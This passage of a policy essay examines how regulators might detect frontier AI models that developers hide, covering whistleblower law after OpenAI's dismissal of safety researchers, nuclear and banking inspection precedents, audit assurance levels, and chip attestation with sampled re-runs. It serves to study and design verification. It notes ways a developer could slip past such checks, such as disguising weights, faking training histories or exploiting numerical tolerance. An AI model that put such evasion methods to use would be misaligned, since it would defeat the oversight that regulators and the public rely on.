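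There is too little public evidence to decide who is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. Those reasons would not have stopped it from giving the researchers a written explanation, which they say they never received. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they were troublesome.

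Casar and his colleagues sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October, asking among other things what the researchers had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut ties with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Its agreement with Apollo, however, limits the evaluators' private conversations with staff. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, but employees with those fears would probably not confirm it publicly.

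### Who and what SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 requires reports from companies and also protects some of their employees. It defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The three researchers would probably qualify, but an engineer who trains an undeclared model or a scientist who uses it might not. The definition does not mention contractors.

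SB 53 protects a covered employee's report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent the report.

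SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. The METR staff working inside Anthropic are not its employees, so anyone at Anthropic who talks to them relies on the company's permission, not on SB 53. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgment on whether the dismissals were right.

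The researchers might have a better legal argument based on what they told their own managers. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court would then have to examine OpenAI's undisclosed evidence of a breach of trust. But the researchers would first have to show that their concerns about monitoring met the law's standard of danger.

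An employee who knows only that an unlisted model exists has a harder problem. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which predates SB 53, protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency, but a developer does not necessarily violate SB 53 by leaving a model out of its confidential summaries. The employee also cannot normally read those summaries, so he or she may not know whether the company has declared the model.

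SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell its officers and directors about reports at least quarterly. If the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face attack had used such a channel, their warning should have reached the directors within three months, but nobody outside the company would have received it.

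### A federal bill and a European channel

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it when OpenAI dismissed the researchers. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation and later go to court. The bill would help an engineer who does not qualify as a covered employee in California, but it would not protect disclosures to a private evaluator.

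Another federal proposal could weaken California's protections. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly promoting. It would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. If the bill became law, SB 53 would impose far fewer duties on developers, so their employees would have fewer violations to report.

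The EU's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language. Staff can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who made the report. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected workers who report breaches of the Act, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. It covers contractors and former staff, and in limited circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example when danger is imminent.

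A worker in Dublin has broader protection than one in San Francisco. Someone in California can use the European channel, but would probably not be able to use European employment law to get a job back from an American company. The AI Office might also conclude that the Act doesn't cover the reported model because the company uses it only internally, though the office would still have learned that the model exists.

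### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. A month later, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

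Another dispute from that period resembles the one in 2026. OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. By his account in Mowshowitz (2024), *OpenAI #8*, the main reason was that he had shared a memo with outside researchers, although he had first removed its confidential information. The company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–28. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI similarly claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him for repeatedly warning about its chatbot (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

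SB 53 now prohibits contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. But an employee who remembers these cases might still decide that winning a lawsuit years later would not make up for losing a job now.

### How likely is at least one report?

Suppose n people know about a concealed model, and each has an independent probability q of reporting it within a given period. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is:

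1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.5%, the chance of a report is 63% with 200 people but only 10% with 20. Nobody has measured q, and it would vary greatly with the person and the secret. The table shows the result under some other assumptions.

| Assumption | 20 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 0.5% chance of reporting | 10% | 63% |
| Fear of dismissal halves this to 0.25% | 5% | 39% |
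| In half of cases nobody dares to report; otherwise each has a 1% chance | 9% | 43% |
| Better protection raises the chance to 2% | 33% | 98% |

A company can reduce n by telling fewer people, and it may have a good reason to. NDTV reported that employees with access to OpenAI's code had long been able to see technical details of projects unrelated to their own, and its sources worried that foreign governments could steal the information. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. These controls protect secrets from theft, but they also leave fewer people who could report a hidden model. IM1, for example, had few users.

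The third row shows the effect of correlated silence. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 0.5%, but a shared cause, such as a recent dismissal, can silence everyone at once. This matters much more for the larger group, because adding people does not help when none of them will speak. The chance of a report cannot exceed 50% under this assumption, however large the group is. People may also stay silent because each expects someone else to report, in which case q falls as n rises.

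The longer a company conceals something, the more likely someone is to report it. If 20 people each have an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it every year, the chance of at least one report over three years is 26%. The later chances would probably be lower, because someone who has accepted a secret for a year has already decided once to keep it.

Many AI company employees are worried. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the summer's petition for slower AI development. Signing a petition reveals no company secrets, so the two dozen sources who described unreleased models to Mills are better evidence that some employees will take risks. However, those sources spoke anonymously, and to a journalist rather than a regulator.

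### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Companies can reasonably object that protecting disclosures makes it easier to steal from them. A law that protected every disclosure to any self-described safety group would give thieves an obvious excuse. In October, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

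This objection is weak when the secret is only that a model exists. An employee can give the Attorney General a codename, a date and the name of a computing cluster without revealing how the model works. The objection is stronger in the OpenAI dispute, because the safety concern was about a design that made a model harder to monitor, and that design was also a valuable secret. An employee could not fully explain the danger without revealing some of the design. Such a report should go to someone who has the technical knowledge to understand it and a legal duty to keep it confidential.

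Employees will also make mistakes. Someone might report an unfamiliar codename as a hidden model when the company has already declared that model under another name. If 2,000 technical employees each had a 0.5% chance of making such a mistake in a year, a regulator would receive about ten false reports a year. It could resolve most of them by asking the company which declared model the codename refers to and checking the answer. Handling these reports would be a small burden compared with missing a real case.

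Vague reports are a bigger problem. Platformer criticised the 2024 letter for offering few details, and a regulator could do little with a general warning that a company is reckless. Even a precise report helps only if someone can follow it up. California's Attorney General says he has struggled to get full answers from OpenAI despite a public incident and subpoenas. But an employee could tell him which model to ask about and which records to demand, and OpenAI would find it harder to answer such specific requests with blog posts.

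### Making reports easier

The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz calls these rules an important early test of the company's promises. Clear rules would protect careful employees from accidental violations and make it harder to use an unwritten rule as a pretext, while placing very little burden on OpenAI. But a company that was hiding a model could also write clear rules that forbid employees from mentioning it.

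Legislators could extend SB 53's protection to everyone who works on or uses a frontier model, including contractors. They could also protect disclosures to outside evaluators, but only those the developer has already admitted and bound by confidentiality agreements. This would answer much of Bullock's objection, since employees would gain no right to tell journalists or unvetted groups. It would also prevent a developer from inviting evaluators in and then punishing staff for being frank with them.

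The most useful change for finding hidden models might be to show employees what their company has declared. A regulator could require each developer to let its technical staff read its declared inventory, including internal codenames. Once a year, the regulator would ask them directly and confidentially whether they know of any frontier model missing from it. An employee would no longer have to guess what the company had declared, find the right office and decide alone to start a dispute. If each person who knew about a hidden model had an independent 10% chance of answering honestly, a group of 20 would have an 88% chance of exposing it.

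A company might object that the list would leak, or that it would reveal projects to staff who don't need to know about them. The company could limit each entry to a codename, an approximate size and a start date, which would reveal little to a rival. For the most secret projects, the regulator could keep the list and ask employees to name the models they had worked with.

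## Inspectors with legal powers in nuclear energy and banking

A regulator would need legal powers to make a developer show the regulator's staff the inventory and answer for anything missing. Nuclear and banking supervisors have had comparable powers for decades. The distinction between correctness and completeness also comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to make sure that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept these checks. According to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, the IAEA must verify that a country's declarations are both correct and complete.

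### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* is the template for these agreements. A country first declares all its nuclear material and divides its facilities into "material balance areas", with separate accounts for each. Operators measure what enters and leaves an area and periodically count what is there.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If the physical count finds 517 kg, the plant has 3 kg of "material unaccounted for". The IAEA reports this figure together with the accuracy of the measurements. If the measurements could be wrong by 4 kg, the missing 3 kg may be only an error, but inspectors also can't rule out that somebody took a few kilograms. An account of compute has the same weakness, because a gap smaller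 than the measurement error could be either a mistake or hidden use.

Nuclear inspectors take their own measurements and samples, and check one plant's shipping records against the receiving plant's records. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

The IAEA template also limits how intrusive inspectors can be. On routine visits, they may access only agreed "strategic points" and the required records. They must give at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week at most others, although they may make some random visits unannounced. A country can reject a particular inspector and send officials to accompany the others, as long as the officials don't delay the inspections. The IAEA must protect commercial secrets, and can study especially sensitive designs on the country's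 premises without taking copies away.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

For about twenty years, inspectors applied these methods almost entirely to places that governments had declared. In 1991, they uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement in force. Iraq's revised declaration that year listed previously known assets reasonably accurately but omitted every site built specifically for the secret programme. Inspectors could have confirmed every listed item without learning that the programme existed.

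The IAEA acknowledges that its system then had "limited capability" to check whether countries' declarations were complete. It had broader legal authority than it used. The countries that drafted the template had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to reported material, and the IAEA could request special inspections elsewhere if a country's information was inadequate. But it had no routine way to find out where else to look.

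In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol to address this. A country that adopts the protocol declares more of its nuclear activities, including some research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, and can ask to take environmental samples at locations the country never declared. Enrichment leaves tiny traces of uranium on surfaces, so a swab can reveal enrichment that a country didn't declare. The IAEA also began to assess each country as a whole instead of one facility at a time.

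Even so, it is hard to confirm that a country has declared all its nuclear material. The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA, 182 countries had comprehensive agreements in 2024, and 137 of them also had the protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 countries, or 41% of those with comprehensive agreements.

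Inspectors can be denied both information and access, as they have been in Iran. Iran deceived the IAEA about its nuclear activities for twenty years through a "policy of concealment" (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). It has also kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In November 2026, it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran has told the IAEA about one enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA doesn't know its exact location.

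The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot force it to admit inspectors. A national regulator has more power over a company on its own territory, because it can go to court or withdraw a licence.

### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at operating nuclear power plants. Charnock and colleagues cite section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations as the legal basis for the commission's onsite reviews. The section requires each plant to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to a regular employee's, subject to identity and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The law thus requires nuclear plants to provide roughly what Altman voluntarily promised AI evaluators. The commission also limits how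 long an inspector can stay at one plant, to keep inspectors from growing too close to its staff.

Large American banks have resident examiners too. Section 481 of the federal banking code lets those from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Federal employees who unlawfully disclose a company's trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. Senior examiners who leave the government must generally wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised.

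These powers did not stop JPMorgan Chase from losing at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives in 2012, while OCC examiners were working inside the bank. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that JPMorgan had not told the OCC when the portfolio grew tenfold in 2011. The bank left data about the portfolio out of routine reports in early 2012. The examiners failed to notice the omission, did not investigate repeated breaches of the bank's risk limits, and tolerated its resistance to requests for detailed trading data. When the press reported the trades, the OCC at first accepted the bank's assurances that nothing was wrong.

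The examiners had the right to see the portfolio but relied too much on the bank's own reports to learn what needed attention. An AI inspector with full access could make the same mistake with a developer's list of models. The regulator would need to notice when an expected report stops arriving, and inspectors would need to start some checks from records the reporting team did not prepare.

### What to count in place of uranium

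Accounting works for nuclear material because a kilogram that leaves a plant is no longer there. But an engineer can copy model weights in minutes and leave the original unchanged, so counting the originals would not reveal that a copy was made. A developer can also delete a model from one server and keep a backup on another.

Chips are a better unit to count, because every copy of a model needs them to run. If a developer starts the quarter with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and retires 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. They could then account for the hours those chips ran. This would limit how much work an undeclared model could do on the counted chips, but it would not reveal stored weights or a copy that a thief or a partner was running elsewhere.

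| Nuclear safeguards | Possible equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kilograms of nuclear material | Chips and the hours they run | The count doesn't show which model ran |
| Material balance area | One computing cluster | A developer can quickly move work to another cluster |
| Shipping and receiving records | The cloud company's bills and the developer's logs | Google and some others own their chips, so there may be no outside bill |
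| Seals and cameras | Job logs that reveal tampering, and alerts when someone copies weights | The developer normally runs the systems that record both |
| Agreed strategic points | Job scheduler, list of models, weight storage and monitoring system | Some machines may not be connected to them |
| Access to undeclared sites | Access to any cluster the developer uses, including rented ones | The cluster may be abroad |

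Inspection is legally harder when a developer rents its data centres, because a right to enter OpenAI's offices would not cover a building that Microsoft or Oracle owns. The law would have to cover the cloud companies too, which would give inspectors a second set of records to compare with the developer's, much as they have when nuclear material moves between two plants. A developer could still hide work by renting chips abroad or through another company, so inspectors would also need customer records and cooperation from other governments.

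### An unannounced visit to an AI developer

Surprise inspections matter more for AI than for uranium enrichment because a developer can stop a model in seconds. A country can't dismantle an enrichment plant overnight, and uranium traces may survive a clean-up. If a hidden model runs a fifth of the time, inspectors who arrive at five random moments have a 67% chance of catching it running at least once. With a day's notice, the developer could switch it off before every visit.

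The inspectors should first ask for the list of jobs running at that moment and secure a copy of recent logs before anyone can edit them. They could then make four checks:

1. Pick jobs at random from the cluster's log and identify the weights that each one loaded.
2. Look for those weights in the model registry, the developer's internal catalogue of models and versions, and in its declaration to the regulator.
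3. Read the access lists to see who can use the model, and which code, data and networks it can reach.
4. Find the same job in the monitoring records, and ask which accounts are exempt from monitoring.

The first two checks test the inventory, the third tests use, and the fourth tests controls. The inspectors start from the machines, so they could find a model missing from the registry. A visit to OpenAI in late July might have exposed the leftover version of IM1. Inspectors would also need to count chips and check the cloud company's records, in case the log was false or incomplete.

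Inspectors could repeat some checks less often than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, followed by those about access controls and logging, then those about governance. An inspectorate might therefore sample jobs every week but review the company's decision-making once a year. Inspectors would need to check new permissions for an important model promptly, because a single change can make an old finding irrelevant.

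### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. They have private auditors in mind, with governments probably involved at the top level. One reason for the scale is an error they call "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a company's main product is safe but misses a riskier internal model. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from a short test of one system to continuous checks on the whole company:

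| Level | What the auditor gets | Deception it should withstand | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, and limited internal information | Almost none, because the auditor largely trusts the company's statements | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | At least several months with key systems, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | Selective use of favourable test results, but not sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
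| AAL-3 | Several years with all models, full computing accounts and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with hardware tests and short-notice site visits | Determined deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and inference jobs | Possibly late 2027 |

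The estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An AAL-2 audit could miss an undeclared model, because the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are representative. AAL-3 would help with large training runs, but the auditor might certify only that no hidden run exceeded an agreed size, and thousands of internal agents could use less computing than that. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Strong assurance about hidden internal inference would require AAL-4, which they considered infeasible when they wrote.

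METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest current practice to AAL-2. It also resembles AAL-3 in giving METR staff-level access with no fixed end date, but METR has no authority to examine everything, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced full accounts of its computing. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 because they provide unusually deep access to some models, but only for selected questions and limited periods.

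Money is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least $400 million a year on evaluation. Auditors lack proven methods for the higher levels and have no right to insist on access. They could partly make up for the missing right by drawing an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

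### Capture and political pressure

Inspectors who spend years inside a company may come to see problems as its managers do, or hope for a job there. Rotation and cooling-off periods reduce this risk but don't remove it. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, so developers would no longer choose who assesses them.

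Governments can compromise inspectors too. Officials at the US testing centre for AI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration could use such an arrangement to protect a favoured company or harass a critic. Laws could make this harder by specifying whom inspectors report to, how the government can dismiss their leaders, and what inspectors must publish.

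### Finding enough inspectors

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. Political turmoil also makes recruitment harder. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer with ties to OpenAI, reports that officials hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the testing centre, then fired him within days.

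This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is deceptive, but a smaller one for checking an inventory. Gomez and colleagues note that conventional IT and security auditors have many of the skills needed to review access controls and logs. A small group of AI specialists could support a larger team of these auditors.

A shortage of inspectors could also hurt smaller developers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, warns that long waits for approval could work like a ban. It describes the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill under which government-licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safety plans are adequate, including for internal use. By its account, the assessments would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending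 over three years. The bill would also have a federal watchdog study the supply and independence of assessors every year. A high threshold makes sense while inspectors are scarce, but this one, like SB 53's, would leave out a well-funded developer with little revenue. Checking models already in use, rather than approving each one first, would also cause fewer delays.

### Security and the limits on searches

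Admitting inspectors creates a security risk, but the risk is smaller when they are checking an inventory, because they need to identify each set of weights but don't need a copy. A developer could show them the most sensitive records on its own premises, as countries may do with nuclear designs. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work and restricting what they take off site. Supervision should not let the developer choose which records inspectors see.

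The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it noted that it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI developers have far fewer rules to follow than these industries, so they would have a good argument that the exception doesn't cover them.

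Inspections can still be a surprise when a warrant is required. Under *Barlow's*, inspectors can seek a warrant without telling the company, and can justify it with a neutral inspection plan instead of evidence of a crime. Demanding records is harder, because under *Patel* a business must usually have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before handing them over. The Court allowed officers to guard a hotel's guest register in the meantime if they reasonably suspected that someone would tamper with it. An AI inspection law could similarly require the developer to preserve its job logs with an independent custodian until a judge decides whether inspectors may read them.

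## Hardware attestation of what runs on AI chips

An independent custodian can stop a developer from editing its job logs later, but cannot tell whether the logs were true when the developer's software wrote them. Remote attestation could give inspectors a record that is harder to fake, because each chip signs a statement about the software it is running and a distant party can check the signature. Most research on using attestation for AI concerns treaties between rival governments. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet, but a domestic regulator could use some of the same methods with less effort.

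### How remote attestation works

Suppose a regulator wants to know what software is running on a chip in a developer's data centre. The exchange has five steps:

1. During manufacturing, the chipmaker fixes a secret key in the chip, which nobody should be able to read or copy. It also certifies a matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. As the chip starts up, it measures each piece of its basic software by computing a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the software produces a completely different hash.
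3. The regulator sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge and its stored hashes with the secret key, and sends them back.
5. The regulator checks the signature with the public key and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

The key stops another machine from answering in the chip's place. The fresh challenge stops the developer from changing the software and then resending an earlier reply. A related feature, secure boot, prevents a chip from starting with unapproved software.

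This exchange identifies the chip's firmware and operating system, but usually not the AI model, which engineers load afterwards as data. The start-up hashes would be identical whether the operating system later ran a declared model or a secret one. To identify the models, the regulator needs approved system software that logs every model it loads.

### What current chips support

According to Baker and colleagues, by mid-2025 Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore had built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that includes secure boot. It lets several parties contribute encrypted data to a program they have all inspected. The hardware then runs only that program and signs the result. A regulator could use this to test a developer's model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried such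 a test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

Customers mostly use Confidential Computing to hide their data from the cloud company that owns the chips. These customers want it on, so it can be optional. But a developer with something to hide would want to disable it, so a regulator would need chips where nobody could turn it off without being noticed.

Security hardware has a poor record. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' products, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies. Chipmakers can fix some flaws with a firmware update, but they can't change the silicon after manufacture. Some products have improved. For example, breaking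 into an up-to-date iPhone is much harder than it was ten years ago.

Security features can slow an AI chip down or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. Several experts told Baker and colleagues that chips would be safer with a separate region reserved for security, which Nvidia's chips lacked. Their report concludes that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined attack. If flaws in these features proved permanent, replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

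But this judgement is about treaties, where the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the developer might be working together under government orders. California or the EU's AI Office would face an easier problem with a company like OpenAI, which mostly runs Nvidia chips in other companies' buildings. A regulator could reasonably trust Nvidia's keys and ask the cloud company to make sure nobody tampers with the servers. Google is a harder case because it also designs its own AI chips, so the regulator would have no outside company to rely on.

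### How a model is tied to the record

A developer can identify a model to a regulator without handing over the weights, by giving the regulator a hash of them. This is called a commitment, because the developer cannot later substitute other weights without changing the hash. The regulator learns almost nothing about the model, but can recognise it if inspectors later find it on a server.

Commitments help with models that developers retrain every week, since each version gets its own hash and nobody has to decide whether it deserves a new name. But hashes don't show how similar two versions are. A trivial correction and a completely new model both produce a new hash, so the developer would still have to explain what had changed.

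Next, the developer logs its work in segments, such as one answer from a model or a short stretch of a training run. For each segment, it records the time, the chips used, and hashes of the weights, inputs, and outputs. In the strongest version, the chip itself signs this record, which Baker and colleagues call a workload certificate. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

The regulator then picks segments at random. The developer must produce the original inputs and weights inside a secured computer room, where the regulator's program checks that they match the hashes, reruns the computation and compares the results. If the developer had logged a declared model but used a secret one, the results would normally differ.

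If a fraction p of the logged segments are false and the regulator checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1% false segments and 300 checks:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The table gives the chances for other numbers of checks. Cankaya calculated them in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

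| Random checks | Chance of catching 1% false segments | Chance of catching 0.1% false segments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% |

The number of checks needed to detect secret work in 1% of segments hardly depends on the size of the log, so auditing a billion segments takes about as many checks as auditing a million. But 1% of a billion segments is 10 million, so a regulator who worries about a fixed amount of hidden computing needs more checks as the developer grows.

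The formula also assumes that every check of a false segment exposes it. If re-running exposed only half of the false segments checked, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching a 1% false rate, not 95%.

### Work that never enters the log

Sampling can only test what the developer logged. If the developer runs a secret model and logs nothing, all 300 checks may still pass.

Baker and colleagues outline a design in which the chip's locked system software signs a certificate for every job. The developer cannot delete a certificate or prevent the chip from making one. The design depends on secure boot being permanently enabled. The system software would also have to recognise weights that the developer had disguised, for example by scrambling them or splitting them into pieces, a problem nobody has fully solved.

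The regulator could also compare the log with independent measurements of the chips' total computing or power use. As with outside compute estimates, the difference between the two would give a much more useful upper bound on the size of hidden training runs than on the use of hidden agents.

Cankaya suggests a more direct test for spare capacity. The regulator fills a server's free memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back within a tight deadline. A server that had deleted some of the data to make room for a secret model could not answer in time. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling their disks hours, so the developer would lose some computing time at each test. The test does not work if the server can quickly fetch the missing data from another machine.

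### Why a re-run may not match

Two honest runs of the same model on the same question can give different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because the 1 is lost in rounding, and 1 if it subtracts first.

A language model does billions of such additions for each word, and AI chips divide them up differently depending on how many requests they are handling together. The resulting sums differ only slightly, but this can occasionally change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

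A regulator could accept results that are close enough. Statistical tests can already determine with high confidence whether a model produced a given text. But any tolerance gives a dishonest developer some room to hide information in the small differences or to blame a mismatch on them.

Cankaya thinks exact re-runs are possible without slowing the developer down much. The developer would have to avoid operations whose order varies unpredictably, and record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. He has demonstrated this with an emulator for Qwen3 4B, a small openly available model. The emulator is slow, and success with a small model doesn't prove the method would work on a frontier model spread across hundreds of chips.

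Training is harder to check. A regulator can re-run the steps between two saved versions of a model and check whether the result roughly matches the second version. But a developer might construct a fake training history that passes such spot checks. Baker and colleagues list tests to detect these fakes among the unsolved research problems.

### Six layers of verification

No single method so far looks safe against a government or company determined to cheat, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement by itself. Each layer has to establish whether the declared models and outputs came about as the developer claims, whether the declared models pass the required tests, whether the declared work accounts for all use of the known data centres, and whether any hidden data centres exist.

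| Layer | What it observes | What it assumes | How ready it was in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Models, code and data from inside the chip | Nobody can tamper with the features or switch them off unnoticed | Available in limited forms that skilled attackers could probably break |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps capture enough traffic, in a form the verifier can read | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
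| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | The verifier can predict what honest work looks like and re-run samples of it | Possible to add to existing chips, but the analysis is incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Somebody who knows about a violation will speak | Usable soon, with unclear reliability |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Some of those involved cannot lie convincingly | Usable soon, with unclear reliability |
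| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | A government has good spies, and others believe what it reports | In use already, but hard for third parties to check |

The layers are useful together because they fail in different ways. If a developer broke its chips' security features to stop them from logging a secret job, the power sensors might still record more electricity than the logged jobs would use. Sensors cannot easily distinguish two similar models, but a chip's signed certificate or a tap could. Devices inside known data centres can't detect a hidden one, but construction workers, suppliers and spies might know about it. Tracking chips from the factory until their destruction would also help, because a hidden data centre would need a supply of them.

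The possibility of whistleblowing also protects the technical layers. To defeat the chips' security, a developer would need engineers to find a flaw and perhaps technicians to open servers, and any of them could report the attempt.

However, the three layers that rely on people can all fail at once. A small, loyal group could withhold reports, rehearse for interviews and stay off monitored communications. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so it has been hard to limit knowledge of a large project to a few people. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may need to know about a project, and the technical layers will matter more.

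A domestic regulator could not use all six, because most democracies would rightly object to intelligence agencies watching their own companies. It would have subpoenas instead, and it could combine interviews and protected reports with signed logs from the cloud companies' chips. That combination would already be much stronger than anything California or the EU has now.

### Approval before internal use under MIRI's proposal

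Cankaya's system does not rely on the security of AI chips. He assumes that the United States and China distrust each other completely, and that each controls the companies on its territory. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that two such rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

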